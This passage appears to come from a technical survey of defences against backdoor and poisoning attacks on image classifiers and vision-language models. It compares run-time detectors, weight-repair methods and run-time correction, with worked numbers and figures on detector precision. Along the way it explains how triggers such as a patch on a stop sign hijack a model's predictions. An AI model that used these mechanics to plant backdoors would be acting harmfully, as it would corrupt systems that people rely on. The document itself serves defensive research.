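Discarding as much data as TraceGuard did, but in other ways, did not help. On BadCLIP++, removing random examples left the attack success rate at 88.80%, averaged over three runs, and removing those with the most unusual similarity and density scores left it at 87.87%. TraceGuard left it at 4.20%, close to the 5.60% that remained after removing exactly the poisoned examples.

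The tests don't show whether comparing examples can stop clean-label attacks on ordinary classifiers. The images closest to a speed-limit sign with a yellow square are probably other speed-limit signs. Their labels match, so neighbour support is high, and the label is too common in the dataset to count as a rare phrase. CBV, the only attack in the collection that its inventors describe as clean-label, targets models that generate text. TraceGuard removed 90% of CBV's poisoned examples, but the attack succeeded only 4.4% of the time without a filter, and this rose to 6.8% after filtering.

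## Checking images while the model is in use

A deployed classifier receives images without labels or captions, so a detector has no text to compare them with. The detector also has to decide immediately, which leaves no time for six or eight questions about each image. However, the defender can now compare the suspect model's prediction with that of a clean reference model.

A disagreement between the suspect model and the clean vision-language model can expose attacks that leave no false label in the training set. For example, to use the backdoor from a clean-label attack, the attacker has to put the yellow square on a sign of another class, and the suspect model then gives that sign a false label. The same is true if the attacker edited the model's weights without changing the training data.

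### Earlier comparisons between two models

*Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection* (2020) already compared a suspect model's outputs with those of a separate classifier trained on validation data, and treated disagreement as evidence of a backdoored image. *BaDExpert* (2023) looks for agreement instead. It fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images with wrong labels, so the copy forgets the normal task but keeps the backdoor. The copy and the original then disagree about an ordinary stop sign, but both output "speed limit" if the sign carries the yellow square.

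Both methods need clean data for the task, and BaDExpert also needs the suspect model's weights. A general vision-language model can already recognise many objects, so it can serve as the second model without clean task data or the suspect model's weights.

### How PRISM judges a prediction

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing*, built a detector of this kind, PRISM, and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Several of them had also worked on CGD, which sorts training sets with CLIP. PRISM passes each incoming image through the suspect model and through a frozen CLIP. CLIP then gives every class i a score:

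Sᵢ = λ (v · cᵢ) + (1 − λ) (v · tᵢ)

Here v is the image's embedding, tᵢ is the embedding of a sentence naming the class, and cᵢ is the class's prototype, an average of earlier images. With the default λ = 0.5, sentence and prototype count equally. PRISM then measures how well CLIP's scores support the suspect model's prediction ŷ:

Δ = exp(S_ŷ − highest score of any other class)

If CLIP also ranks the predicted class first, Δ is above 1. The lower Δ is, the stronger the disagreement.

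Suppose the stop sign with the yellow square has a similarity of 0.28 to the stop-sign sentence and 0.80 to the stop-sign prototype, which gives "stop sign" a score of 0.54. The image's similarities to the speed-limit sentence and prototype are 0.25 and 0.70, which gives "speed limit" a score of 0.475. The suspect model outputs "speed limit", so Δ = exp(0.475 − 0.54) = 0.94. If it had output "stop sign", Δ would have been 1.07.

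### Prototypes from the incoming stream

PRISM has no prototypes at first and relies on the sentences alone. Whenever it accepts images as belonging to a class, it updates that class's prototype:

new prototype = (N × old prototype + sum of the new embeddings) / (N + n)

N is the number of images already in the prototype, and n is the number of new ones. PRISM then rescales the result to length 1. The hundredth image has a weight of 1%, so a few odd images late in the stream change the prototype little. PRISM keeps only the averages and counts.

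The ICML summary of *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* describes CLIP as an independent witness. The prototypes make it less independent because they use accepted images labeled with the suspect model's own predictions. CLIP's weights don't change, but the detector learns what each class looks like from the model it is checking.

This probably explains PRISM's results on house numbers. CLIP alone identified only 13.4% of the digits, barely better than guessing, while the suspect model identified 95.5%. With PRISM, accuracy fell by less than 2 points, and none of three attacks succeeded more than 1.8% of the time. Comparing images with sentences could not have achieved this, because CLIP can hardly match the sentences to the right digit. However, if PRISM accepts a triggered image, it adds the image to the prototype of the attacker's target class, which makes the next triggered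 image look more normal.

### The threshold for each class

A Δ of 0.94 may be unusual for one class and routine for another. PRISM therefore tracks the mean μ, standard deviation σ and skewness γ of Δ for each class and sets the threshold at

τ = μ + [ζ + γ(ζ² − 1)/6] σ

with ζ = −2. Without skewness, this is two standard deviations below the mean. Positive skewness means that the distribution has a longer tail on the right, so low values are rarer and the threshold can be closer to the mean. If earlier speed-limit predictions had μ = 1.08, σ = 0.04 and γ = 0.6, the term in brackets is −2 + 0.3 = −1.7 and the threshold is 1.08 − 0.068 = 1.012. The stop sign's Δ of 0.94 is lower, so PRISM rejects the prediction.

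Under Xu and colleagues' formula, raising the threshold for positive skewness increases false rejections, because PRISM accepts only images that score above the threshold. They state the opposite. The skewness correction also made little difference in their ablation, where each version used its own best value of ζ. On traffic signs, the average attack success rate was 3.4% with the correction and 2.8% without it. This comparison doesn't test their main argument for the correction, which is that it lets a ζ of −2 work on every dataset. Without it, the best value was about −2 on CIFAR images and −3 on traffic signs.

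Estimates of skewness are unreliable at first, so PRISM phases in the correction over about the first 100 images. After that, it updates the statistics and prototypes only with images it accepts. These updates are essential for specialised images such as traffic signs, where the attack's success rate rose to 23.7% without them.

When PRISM rejects an image, it replaces the suspect model's prediction with the class that CLIP scores highest, in this case "stop sign". Rejecting a clean image by mistake does no harm if CLIP's label is correct.

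### A clean sign that CLIP gets wrong

Now suppose a clean speed-limit sign, photographed at dusk, scores 0.46 for "speed limit" and 0.49 for "stop sign". The suspect model correctly outputs "speed limit". Δ is exp(−0.03) = 0.97, below the threshold of 1.012, so PRISM replaces a correct label with a wrong one.

If CLIP often has trouble with speed-limit signs, the statistics might be μ = 1.00 and σ = 0.05, with no skewness. The threshold is then 0.90, and the clean sign passes even though CLIP still scores the wrong class higher. But the stop sign with the yellow square, at 0.94, now passes too. The adaptive threshold can compensate for a weak reference model, but only by also letting some real attacks through.

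Rejecting every image on which CLIP and the suspect model disagree would be useless for German traffic signs. In these tests, CLIP alone classified 25.1% of the signs correctly and the suspect models about 98%, so this rule would reject at least 70% of clean images.

### Results on eleven attacks

The main experiments covered patches, blended pictures, warping, triggers that vary by image, and clean-label and clean-image attacks. The table gives averages over eleven attacks. Recall counts only triggered images that fooled the suspect model, and false rejections are a share of the clean images it classified correctly.

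| Dataset | CLIP alone, accuracy | Suspect model, clean accuracy | PRISM, clean accuracy | PRISM, attack success | Recall | False rejections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.7% | 92.0% | 93.2% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 0.3% | 99.1% | 10.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 57.8% | 56.6% | 59.9% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 13.8% |
| Traffic signs | 25.1% | 98.0% | 93.4% | 3.6% | 96.3% | 6.8% |

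Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 96.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 79.0% on traffic signs.

False rejections are more common than the roughly 2% expected from a threshold two standard deviations below the mean of a normal distribution. The selective updates may be partly responsible, because leaving out rejected images removes the lowest values of Δ from the statistics. This raises the mean and shrinks the standard deviation, both of which raise the threshold.

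On CIFAR-10, these rejections did not lower accuracy overall, because CLIP usually supplied the right label and also corrected some of the suspect model's ordinary mistakes. On traffic signs, clean accuracy fell by almost 5 points, which could matter more than the backdoor in a sign-recognition system.

Xu and colleagues also tried averaging the two models' outputs. On CIFAR-10, this gave 94.7% clean accuracy, but the attacks still succeeded 75.7% of the time. The suspect model is probably so confident about triggered images that it outweighs CLIP in an average, whereas PRISM can completely override the suspect model's prediction.

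REFINE, the strongest existing method in the comparison, learns changes to incoming images that are meant to neutralise triggers. PRISM's advantage over REFINE on traffic signs is specific to the two clean-image attacks. These succeeded 25.1% and 93.0% of the time under REFINE and account for nearly all of its average attack success rate of 11.0%, compared with 3.6% for PRISM. The other nine attacks averaged 0.3% under REFINE and 3.1% under PRISM, and REFINE kept clean accuracy at 97.7%.

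The low success rates on CIFAR-10 are also imprecise. They are all 0.0%, 1.1%, 2.2% or 4.4%, which suggests that each attack was tested on about 90 triggered images. Even if an attack failed on all 90 images, its true success rate could still be around 3%.

In a broader test with three attacks on 17 datasets, no attack succeeded more than 6.7% of the time, and the change in clean accuracy ranged from −5.9 to +33.4 points. The large gains are less impressive than they seem because CLIP alone was more accurate than the suspect model on ten of the datasets, where a defender could have used CLIP instead. The results table contains at least one error, a gain of 6.4 points for a model that already scored 99.5%.

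The same comparison works for a model that writes captions. Xu and colleagues replaced the class scores with the similarity between the generated caption and the image. This similarity averaged 0.306 for clean images and 0.010 for triggered ones, and the success rate of a patch attack fell from 100% to 0%. They tested only one captioning model and one attack.

### Comparing encoders that output no label

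Many systems are built on an encoder that outputs only an embedding, such as a self-supervised encoder, which learns from images without labels. A defender has no predicted class to check but can still compare the suspect encoder with clean ones. *The Platonic Defense* (2026) uses DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP 2, a model similar to CLIP, as the clean encoders.

Cosine similarity cannot compare embeddings from separately trained encoders, because their entries don't correspond to one another. The defence therefore trains a network to judge whether the suspect encoder's embedding and the reference embeddings come from the same picture. The network outputs an energy E, which should be low for a match. For each clean picture, training uses one matched set of embeddings and four mismatched ones, with the loss

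L = −log s(−E_match) − Σ log(1 − s(−E_mismatch))

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A matched set with an energy of −3 adds only 0.05 to the loss, but a mismatched set with the same energy adds 3.05, so training pushes its energy up.

If the suspect encoder has a backdoor, the yellow square moves its embedding of the stop sign towards those of speed-limit signs, while the references' embeddings still represent a stop sign. This combination closely resembles the mismatched sets from training, so the network should give it a high energy even though it was never trained on triggers.

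The paper proves that for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched sets is at least the mutual information between the embeddings, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. In the proof, mismatched embeddings come from different pictures chosen at random. A triggered image may not resemble such a mismatch, especially if the attacker's target looks much like the original object, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to attacks.

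The defence can also repair a suspect embedding. A second network learns to recover clean embeddings from noisy ones, using the references as a guide. In use, it moves the suspect embedding step by step towards one that fits the references, and the rest of the system uses the repaired embedding.

On ImageNet, this repair lowered the average success rate of seven attacks on a self-supervised encoder from 99.18% to 3.43%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.60% to 66.49%, compared with 77.47% on clean ones. One attack, Noisy-Alignment, still succeeded about 18% of the time. The energy score's AUROC averaged 0.94 over the seven attacks but was only 0.84 on two of them, so detection was less reliable than one would expect from the repair figures. Against two attacks on CLIP, the success rate after repair was 0%, and accuracy was 54.80% on triggered images and 64.03% on clean ones.

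The defence takes its name from the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that large models trained separately converge on a shared representation of the world. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model with its ten nearest neighbours in a text model. The two lists overlapped by 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 image-text pairs but by only 0.8% in one of 15 million. Agreement between models of the same type stayed stable as the collection grew.

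This finding does little to undermine the main version of the defence, because that version compares image encoders with one another. A variant that uses captions as the reference has weaker support. But Koepke and colleagues found that image and text models agree on broad categories, which may be enough to expose a trigger that makes a model label a dog as an airplane, though perhaps not one that makes it label a beagle as a foxhound.

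### Requirements and delay

Many detectors need more access to the suspect model than those that compare it with a clean one. *DetectViT* (2026), for example, compares attention patterns inside the suspect model, which a company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot see. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy designed CLIPGuard to work without class scores or clean images, but it needs repeated queries. The prompt-tuned detectors of Stein and colleagues can also run at this stage and don't need the suspect model at all.

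| Method | Clean images | Labels | Access to the suspect model | Extra work per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | No verified set, but the early stream should be mostly clean | Class names only | Predictions | One CLIP encoding |
| *The Platonic Defense* | For training | None | Embeddings | Two reference encodings and the comparison network |
| BaDExpert | For fine-tuning | Deliberately wrong ones | Weights | One call to the altered copy |
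| CLIPGuard | None | Class names only | Embeddings | One query per grid cell, and more for each suspicious region |
| Prompt-tuned detectors | For training, with triggered images | "Clean" or "backdoored" | None | One CLIP encoding |

PRISM took 12.5 milliseconds per image on an A100 processor, processing images one at a time. At that speed, it can check 80 images a second, more than most video cameras record. PRISM can compute the sentence embeddings in advance, so the main extra computation is one pass through CLIP's image encoder. Methods that test the suspect model's responses can take much longer. For example, TeCo took almost 0.8 seconds per image in Niu and colleagues' tests, though the hardware may have differed.

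PRISM can also use larger models that generate text, such as Qwen2.5-VL, in place of CLIP. To save time, a small CLIP model first narrows the classes to 100 candidates. Xu and colleagues found that the larger models are slower and unnecessary for most uses.

The computation required by *The Platonic Defense* depends on whether the system only detects triggers or also repairs embeddings. Detection takes one pass through the comparison network. The most accurate repair setting in a speed test took 36 passes, and the main experiments used twice as many repair steps as that setting. Judging from its dimensions, the network has roughly 340 million weights, about four times as many as the encoder it protects, but each pass takes little computation compared with encoding an image because the network processes only three embeddings. The paper reports computation in passes, not milliseconds.

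## Screening images compared with repairing the model

PRISM and other detectors that screen incoming images leave the backdoor in the model, so they have to catch every triggered image an attacker sends. If model repair succeeds, the trigger stops working and images no longer need screening. Repair is difficult because the defender usually doesn't know the trigger and has to find the responsible weights using only clean images.

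### Four ways to change the weights

Fine-pruning (2018) relies on the BadNets finding that some neurons activate only when the trigger is present. The defender passes clean images through the model, deletes the neurons that respond least, and trains the rest on clean images to recover lost accuracy. The method fails when the trigger works through neurons that clean images also activate.

Adversarial neuron pruning, or ANP (2021), deletes the neurons that are most sensitive to small changes in their weights, instead of idle neurons. To find them, it changes each neuron's weights by a small percentage, in whichever direction most reduces accuracy on clean images. This can identify neurons that carry the backdoor, because boosting one slightly can push clean images towards the attacker's label.

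Mode connectivity repair, or MCR (2020), uses the fact that a curve of other good models often connects two trained models. If w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two models, the curve is

w(t) = (1 − t)² w₁ + 2t(1 − t) θ + t² w₂

The second model can be a copy of the suspect model after some further training. The defender trains only θ, on clean images, then picks a model from the middle of the curve, where accuracy should still be high and the backdoor should be weaker.

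I-BAU (2021) creates a substitute for the unknown trigger. It searches for one perturbation δ that makes the model misclassify as many clean images as possible, then adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed images correctly, and repeats:

min over weights, max over δ: average loss on (x + δ, correct label)

All four methods need clean images with correct labels. Researchers commonly allow them 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues, who designed CGD, tested the four methods on CIFAR-10 with that amount. They then replaced the verified images with those CGD had sorted into the clean subset of the poisoned training set. The averages give equal weight to four kinds of attack: fixed triggers, triggers that vary by image, clean-label attacks and clean-image attacks.

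| Method | Attack success, 5% verified | Clean accuracy, 5% verified | Attack success, CLIP-selected | Clean accuracy, CLIP-selected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-pruning | 32.1% | 92.4% | 29.1% | 93.3% |
| ANP | 11.9% | 86.0% | 7.3% | 86.4% |
| MCR | 55.0% | 87.9% | 8.1% | 90.2% |
| I-BAU | 17.3% | 88.7% | 23.3% | 90.9% |

MCR's 87.9% is probably a mistake, because its clean accuracy in the attack-by-attack results never falls below 91%.

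CLIP-selected images are roughly as good as a similar number of human-verified ones, and a defender can have many more of them. CGD's clean subset contains about 70% of the training set, 14 times as much as the verified 5% sample. When Xu and colleagues gave CGD only a tenth of the poisoned training set to sort, its advantage mostly disappeared. MCR's average over the eleven attacks was then 59.3%, compared with 56.2% for the verified images and 10.9% for the large selection.

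The averages also combine very high and very low attack success rates. After I-BAU with verified images, BPP, an attack that reduces the number of colours in the image, still succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 13.1% with CLIP-selected images. For GCB, a clean-image attack, the rate rose from 12.8% with verified images to 86.4% with CLIP-selected ones. It was similar with the small selection (87.6%), so the amount of data is not the cause. The backdoor probably survived because some mislabelled images got into the clean subset and the model was trained further on them.

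### Relearning, unlearning and following CLIP

The four older methods use only the images judged clean. CGD's own repair step also uses the images in the triggered subset, as examples of what the model should stop doing. It continues training the suspect model with the loss

L = L_relearn + 0.025 L_unlearn + 0.0005 L_follow

- L_relearn is the ordinary training loss, −log p(y | x), on the clean subset.
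- L_unlearn is log p(y | x) on the triggered subset. The minus sign is gone, so training lowers the probability of the given label.
- L_follow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between CLIP's probabilities and the model's on the triggered subset. It is zero when they agree.

Suppose the suspect model gives the stop sign with the yellow square a 98% probability of "speed limit" and 1% each for "stop sign" and "warning". CLIP's probabilities, in the same order, were 4.7%, 93.6% and 1.7%, so the divergence is 4.11. If the model moves to 5%, 90% and 5%, the divergence falls to 0.02 and L_unlearn falls from −0.02 to −3.00. Unlearning alone would only push the model away from "speed limit", while the divergence also pulls it toward CLIP's probabilities, which favor "stop sign".

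Xu and colleagues repeated the repair with parts of the loss removed:

| Parts used | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Relearning | 86.3% | 92.9% |
| Unlearning | 93.8% | 88.1% |
| Following CLIP | 33.3% | 34.1% |
| Relearning and unlearning | 53.5% | 93.0% |
| Relearning and following CLIP | 13.5% | 92.9% |
| All three | 0.1% | 93.1% |

Relearning alone does little because ordinary images don't contradict the backdoor. Unlearning alone also fails, which is more surprising, but the gradients suggest a reason. The gradient of L_unlearn with respect to the model's raw score for "speed limit" is proportional in size to 1 − p. At p = 0.999 that is 0.001, or 0.000025 after weighting, so the term hardly affects the images on which the backdoor works best. The gradient of L_follow is the gap between the two models' probabilities, 0.999 − 0.047, or 0.00048 after weighting,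 which is about 19 times as large. Once p has dropped to 0.5, the L_unlearn gradient is about 55 times as large as the L_follow gradient. CLIP's small contribution through L_follow may therefore matter mainly at the start.

With all three parts, the average success rate of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and no attack succeeded more than 0.7% of the time. The best of eight other defences that work on poisoned data reduced the average only to 20.3%. Most of the eight failed completely on at least one kind of attack. For example, DBD, which first learns from the images without their labels, left the clean-label attack SIG with a 97.5% success rate. Clean accuracy under CGD rose from 91.7% to 93.2%, partly because the extra training restored ordinary performance that some attacks had damaged in the suspect model.

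Training the suspect model took 997 seconds, sorting the data then took 60 seconds, and repairing the model took 98 seconds. DBD took seven and a half hours in total.

On CIFAR-100, traffic signs and a subset of ImageNet, CGD reduced average attack success rates to 1.0% or less. The largest loss in average clean accuracy was roughly 0.3 percentage points, which the abstract gives as the largest loss overall. However, for clean-label attacks on traffic signs, clean accuracy fell from 98.4% to 94.7%.

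### Why sorting errors do less damage

A plain filter makes two kinds of mistake that no later step corrects. It removes some clean images from the training data, and it leaves some poisoned examples in. In the ToxicTextCLIP test, the few poisoned examples that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

CGD starts with a model that has already learned from all the images. If a clean stop sign ends up in the triggered subset, the model keeps what it learned from it, because unlearning carries a small weight, other stop signs remain in the clean subset, and CLIP usually predicts the right class. The results at a 1% poisoning rate are good evidence for this. The triggered subset always contains at least 10% of the data, so at least nine in ten of its images were clean. The repair still lowered the average attack success rate from 81.4% to 1.0%, and clean accuracy was 93.4%.

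Missed poisoned examples are the more serious error, because relearning can reinforce them. CGD limits the damage in two ways. It puts borderline images in the mixed subset, which the repair step doesn't use. The poisoned examples it finds also carry the same kind of trigger as those it misses, so unlearning them weakens the effect of the missed ones too. A filter deletes the images it detects, so it can't use them to weaken the attack.

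The repair only works if the sorting finds enough of the poisoned examples. When Xu and colleagues sorted with CLIP's score alone, clean-label attacks still succeeded 46.4% of the time after the repair. When they used the suspect model's score alone, attacks with triggers that vary by image succeeded 57.7% of the time. The average attack success rate stayed low over a wide range of cut-offs and was below 30% at every cut-off they tested. They don't report how many poisoned examples each subset contained, so it is unknown how many the sorting can miss before the repair fails.

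### Repairing CLIP without the poisoned data

CGD needs the training set, which someone who downloads a finished model rarely has. *InverTune*, which Sun, Li and colleagues presented at the security conference NDSS in February 2026, repairs a backdoored CLIP using its weights and a small set of clean data, which need not come from the dataset that the attacker poisoned.

An ordinary classifier has a fixed list of classes, so a defender can test each one as the possible target. CLIP accepts any text, so a defender can't test every possibility. InverTune narrows the search by computing a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors on many images. In a backdoored CLIP, such a pattern tends to make images more similar to the attacker's target, even though it isn't the trigger. If the pattern raises the similarity of many unrelated pictures to "mushroom", "mushroom"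 is probably the target.

The second step reconstructs a trigger for that target. InverTune optimises a mask and a pattern to bring images close to the target text while changing their appearance and their original embeddings as little as possible. The third step compares the activations of clean images with and without the reconstructed trigger, and identifies groups of neurons that react strongly to it. InverTune then fine-tunes only those neurons so that they respond similarly whether or not the trigger is present, while keeping the overall pattern of image-text similarities close to the original.

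This reduced the success rate of BadCLIP from 98.36% to 0.49%, whereas the fine-tuning repair in the BDetCLIP tests largely failed to stop BadCLIP. Sun and colleagues tested six attacks and used a tenth of the clean data that earlier repair methods required. The abstract gives the average loss of clean accuracy as 3.07%. Every later step depends on the first one, so if InverTune identifies the wrong target, it reconstructs the wrong trigger.

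### Restoring parts of the original weights

Many models that write text about images consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small projector that connects them. Developers often adapt such a model to a task by training only the projector, so poisoned fine-tuning data affects only that part. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to repair the model with a method called Perturb-Select-Restore (PSR). The defender needs 256 clean examples and the base model from before fine-tuning.

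PSR borrows ANP's idea of looking for fragile parts. It multiplies each output u of the projector's layers by two numbers:

u′ = u × θ × (1 + δ)

Here δ is a disturbance of at most 1.6%, and θ is a score between 0 and 1 that starts at 1. PSR first finds the disturbances that most increase the error on clean examples. It then adjusts the scores to reduce that error, with a small penalty that pushes every score towards 0. Outputs that are easily disturbed end up with low scores. PSR copies the weights for the lowest-scoring outputs back from the base model and leaves the other weights unchanged.

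Liu and colleagues tested two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, on captioning and question answering under six attacks. After PSR, no attack succeeded more than 1.70% of the time in any of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean data was unreliable. It removed some backdoors entirely, but the patch attack on LLaVA captions still succeeded 99.36% of the time. In one case it removed the backdoor by ruining the model, whose question-answering accuracy fell from 80.43% to 0.20%.

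How much the choice of outputs matters depends on the model. Restoring randomly chosen outputs reduced the patch attack on LLaVA captions to 0.66%, slightly better than PSR's 0.84%. On Qwen3-VL captions, random choice left the attack at 53.52%, compared with 0.90% for PSR.

Restoring all the outputs would be simpler, since it undoes the fine-tuning. Doing so removed all four backdoors tested this way but lowered the caption quality score from over 120 to 68.84. Restoring 30% of the outputs kept the score at 123 or above. However, under VLOOD, an attack that had already reduced LLaVA's question-answering accuracy to 41.60%, PSR lowered it further to 26.57%. PSR also assumes that the backdoor is in the projector, so it would not repair one in the image encoder.

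### Correcting flagged images at run time

A live system has to handle the images its detector flags. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, point out that a car cannot ignore a traffic sign just because it has a suspicious sticker on it. PRISM replaces the suspect model's label with CLIP's, which was right for only 25.1% of traffic signs. FIRE tries to recover the right label from the suspect model, without changing its weights.

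The method assumes that a trigger shifts the model's internal representation of different images in roughly the same direction. FIRE estimates the shift b at several layers from three averages, and subtracts it:

b = ½ (m_flagged − m_clean) + ½ (m_flagged − m_altered)

x′ = x − b

The average m_clean comes from 100 clean images. The other two averages come from the flagged images and from copies of them with blurring and changed colours, which tend to damage a trigger more than the object. Suppose the averages at one layer are (4, 2) for the flagged images, (1, 2) for the clean ones and (2, 2) for the altered copies. Then b = (2.5, 0), and subtracting b moves the representation of a stop sign with a sticker from (4.5, 3) to (2, 3). FIRE passes the result through the remaining layers to get a prediction. It tries this one layer at a time, starting with the earliest, and returns the first prediction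 that differs from the original.

When FIRE was given pairs of images with and without the trigger, its best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of 21 combinations of attack, model and dataset. In use, FIRE has to estimate the shift from flagged images alone, and the results are weaker. By the tenth triggered image, its accuracy ranged from 42% to 89% overall and from 42% to 87% on traffic signs, where it still did better than CLIP's labels would have. ZIP, which cleans the picture with an image generator, was less accurate than FIRE by that point in all 21 combinations. FIRE took 12 to 26 milliseconds per image, while ZIP took about 1.4 seconds.

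These experiments used only triggered images, whereas a real detector also flags clean ones. If a fifth of the flagged images were clean and otherwise typical, m_flagged − m_clean would keep its direction and lose a fifth of its length, which should do limited harm. If four-fifths were clean, as in BackdoorIDS's traffic-sign test, only a fifth of the length would remain. FIRE's rule for choosing a prediction is a bigger problem for the flagged clean images. The rule selects the first prediction that changes, so a correctly labelled clean sign keeps its label only if no layer's correction alters it.

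### Easy datasets and naturally vulnerable models

Most of the figures for the four older repair methods come from CIFAR-10, which is typical of defence papers. Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 of these papers and found that over 73% of defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or the handwritten digits of MNIST, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet benchmark. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and found that defences that looked strong in the original papers were substantially weaker on harder datasets and against less visible attacks. The best average on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor basis for choosing a repair method for another task.

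CGD has also been tested on larger images, from the full ImageNet. After repair, three attacks succeeded at most 0.5% of the time, though clean accuracy fell by 3.1 points in one case. Few of the reviewed defences screen a dataset before training, so independent comparisons of that approach are scarce. Abad and colleagues also found that papers almost never report running time or memory use, which makes CGD's timings unusually informative.

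Before repairing a downloaded model, a defender may want to know whether it has a backdoor. Teams in TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, worked on this question for several years from 2020. They received collections of clean and backdoored models and had to tell them apart. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, gives AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.93 for the best detectors that reconstruct triggers in five rounds on image classifiers.

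False positives remained a problem, partly because clean models have weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow. A detector that searches for small patterns with large effects can find this shortcut and report an attack that never happened. The birthday-cake pictures in Conceptual Captions similarly looked like a planted backdoor.

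Wrongly flagging an image means checking it again or losing a training example, while wrongly flagging a model can lead the defender to discard it or repair it unnecessarily. An unnecessary repair with ANP could lower clean accuracy by several points. Reese and colleagues also describe complete removal as unsolved, since a repaired model may keep part of the backdoor that the defender's tests don't activate.

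### Three situations

| | Downloaded model without its data | Untrusted dataset | Live service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main options | InverTune for CLIP, PSR for a fine-tuned projector, ANP or I-BAU for classifiers | VDC or TraceGuard before training, CGD after it | PRISM, or a detector followed by FIRE |
| Needs | Weights and clean examples, plus the base model for PSR | A clean reference model, but no verified clean images | Predictions for PRISM; internal representations and 100 clean images for FIRE |
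| Cost | One repair and often some clean accuracy | Six or eight questions per image for VDC; under three minutes after training for CGD on CIFAR-10 | About 12 to 26 ms per image on an A100, plus the detector that FIRE needs |
| Main failure | Part of the backdoor survives unnoticed | A filter leaves enough poisoned examples to train a new backdoor, or CGD's sorting misses a whole kind of attack | A missed image succeeds, or a false alarm changes a correct label |

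Repair is the natural first step for a downloaded model because the defender has no training images to screen. If the base model is available and the fine-tuning adds little, going back to it is safer than any repair. Otherwise, it makes sense to keep checking incoming images after the repair, since a test on clean images cannot show that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues likewise advise organisations to combine several safeguards, including run-time filters.

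With an untrusted dataset, the choice depends on whether the defender needs a single clean classifier or a clean dataset. CGD is better for a single classifier because it tolerates many false alarms and handles clean-label attacks, which VDC cannot detect. But it leaves the dataset poisoned, so the next model trained on it needs its own repair. Someone who publishes the data or trains many models on it has more reason to filter first, even if that means losing some clean images.

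An operator of a live service who only rents the model cannot repair it or use FIRE, so the remaining option is comparison with a clean model, as in PRISM. An operator who owns the model can screen images at run time while preparing a repair, and a flagged image may provide the first example of the trigger.

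## False alarms and missed images

A flagged image can give a defender a first example of the trigger only if it is backdoored. Most flagged images may be clean, because even a good detector flags some clean images and a typical dataset has far more clean images than backdoored ones. This can be hard to see from the accuracy figures in detector papers.

### What an accuracy of 96% allows

Stein and colleagues tested their first detector on every clean test image and on a backdoored copy of each, so exactly half of the test set carried a trigger. If R is recall and F is the false positive rate, accuracy on such a set is

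A = (R + 1 − F) / 2

and therefore F = R + 1 − 2A. Recall cannot exceed 1, so

F ≤ 2(1 − A)

By the same reasoning, recall is at least 2A − 1.

The detector's best accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.45%, for the l0-inv trigger, which means 710 errors on 10,000 clean and 10,000 backdoored images. If all 710 were false alarms, the detector would have missed no backdoored images, but its false positive rate would be 7.1%, or 71,000 false alarms per million clean images. If all 710 were misses, there would be no false alarms and recall would be 92.9%.

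For scattered pixels, where accuracy was 58.89%, the bound is almost useless. The false positive rate could be as high as 82.2%, and recall as low as 17.8%.

All six runs use the same clean test images, and in the l0-inv run the detector flagged at most 7.1% of them. The false-alarm rate can vary because each run trains on a different set of five attacks, but it probably doesn't vary enormously. If it was also at most 7.1% in the scattered-pixel run, recall there was between 17.8% and 24.9%. The detector would then have missed at least three-quarters of the triggered images, which is hard to tell from its 59% accuracy.

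### The same detector when triggers are rare

Suppose a detector has 96% recall and a 4% false positive rate. Its precision depends on the share of images that are backdoored:

| Images | Backdoored | Caught | Missed | Clean images flagged | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 9,600 | 400 | 400 | 96% |
| 50,000 | 500 | 480 | 20 | 1,980 | 19.5% |
| 3,000,000 | 300 | 288 | 12 | 119,988 | 0.24% |

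The first row is a balanced test like the one above. The second is a dataset the size of CIFAR-10's training set with 1% of its images backdoored. The third matches the attack in which Carlini and Terzis planted 300 examples among 3 million. In general, if π is the share of backdoored images,

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the third case, half the flags would be correct only if the false positive rate were about 0.0096%, or one false alarm per 10,400 clean images. VDC's average false positive rate on ImageNet-100 is 1.55%, about 160 times as high.

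Low precision matters much less to someone who only wants a safe training set than to someone who wants to know whether an attack took place. In the third case, deleting everything flagged removes 4% of the data, including 288 of the 300 poisoned examples, which may be worthwhile for safe training. Looking for evidence of an attack by checking every flagged image for five seconds would take a person 167 hours, and they still might not recognise a faint trigger.

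VDC, which uses questions about each image, showed the same effect in practice. Its precision fell from 78% to 25% when Zhu and colleagues lowered the poisoned share of CIFAR-10 from 9% to 0.9%.

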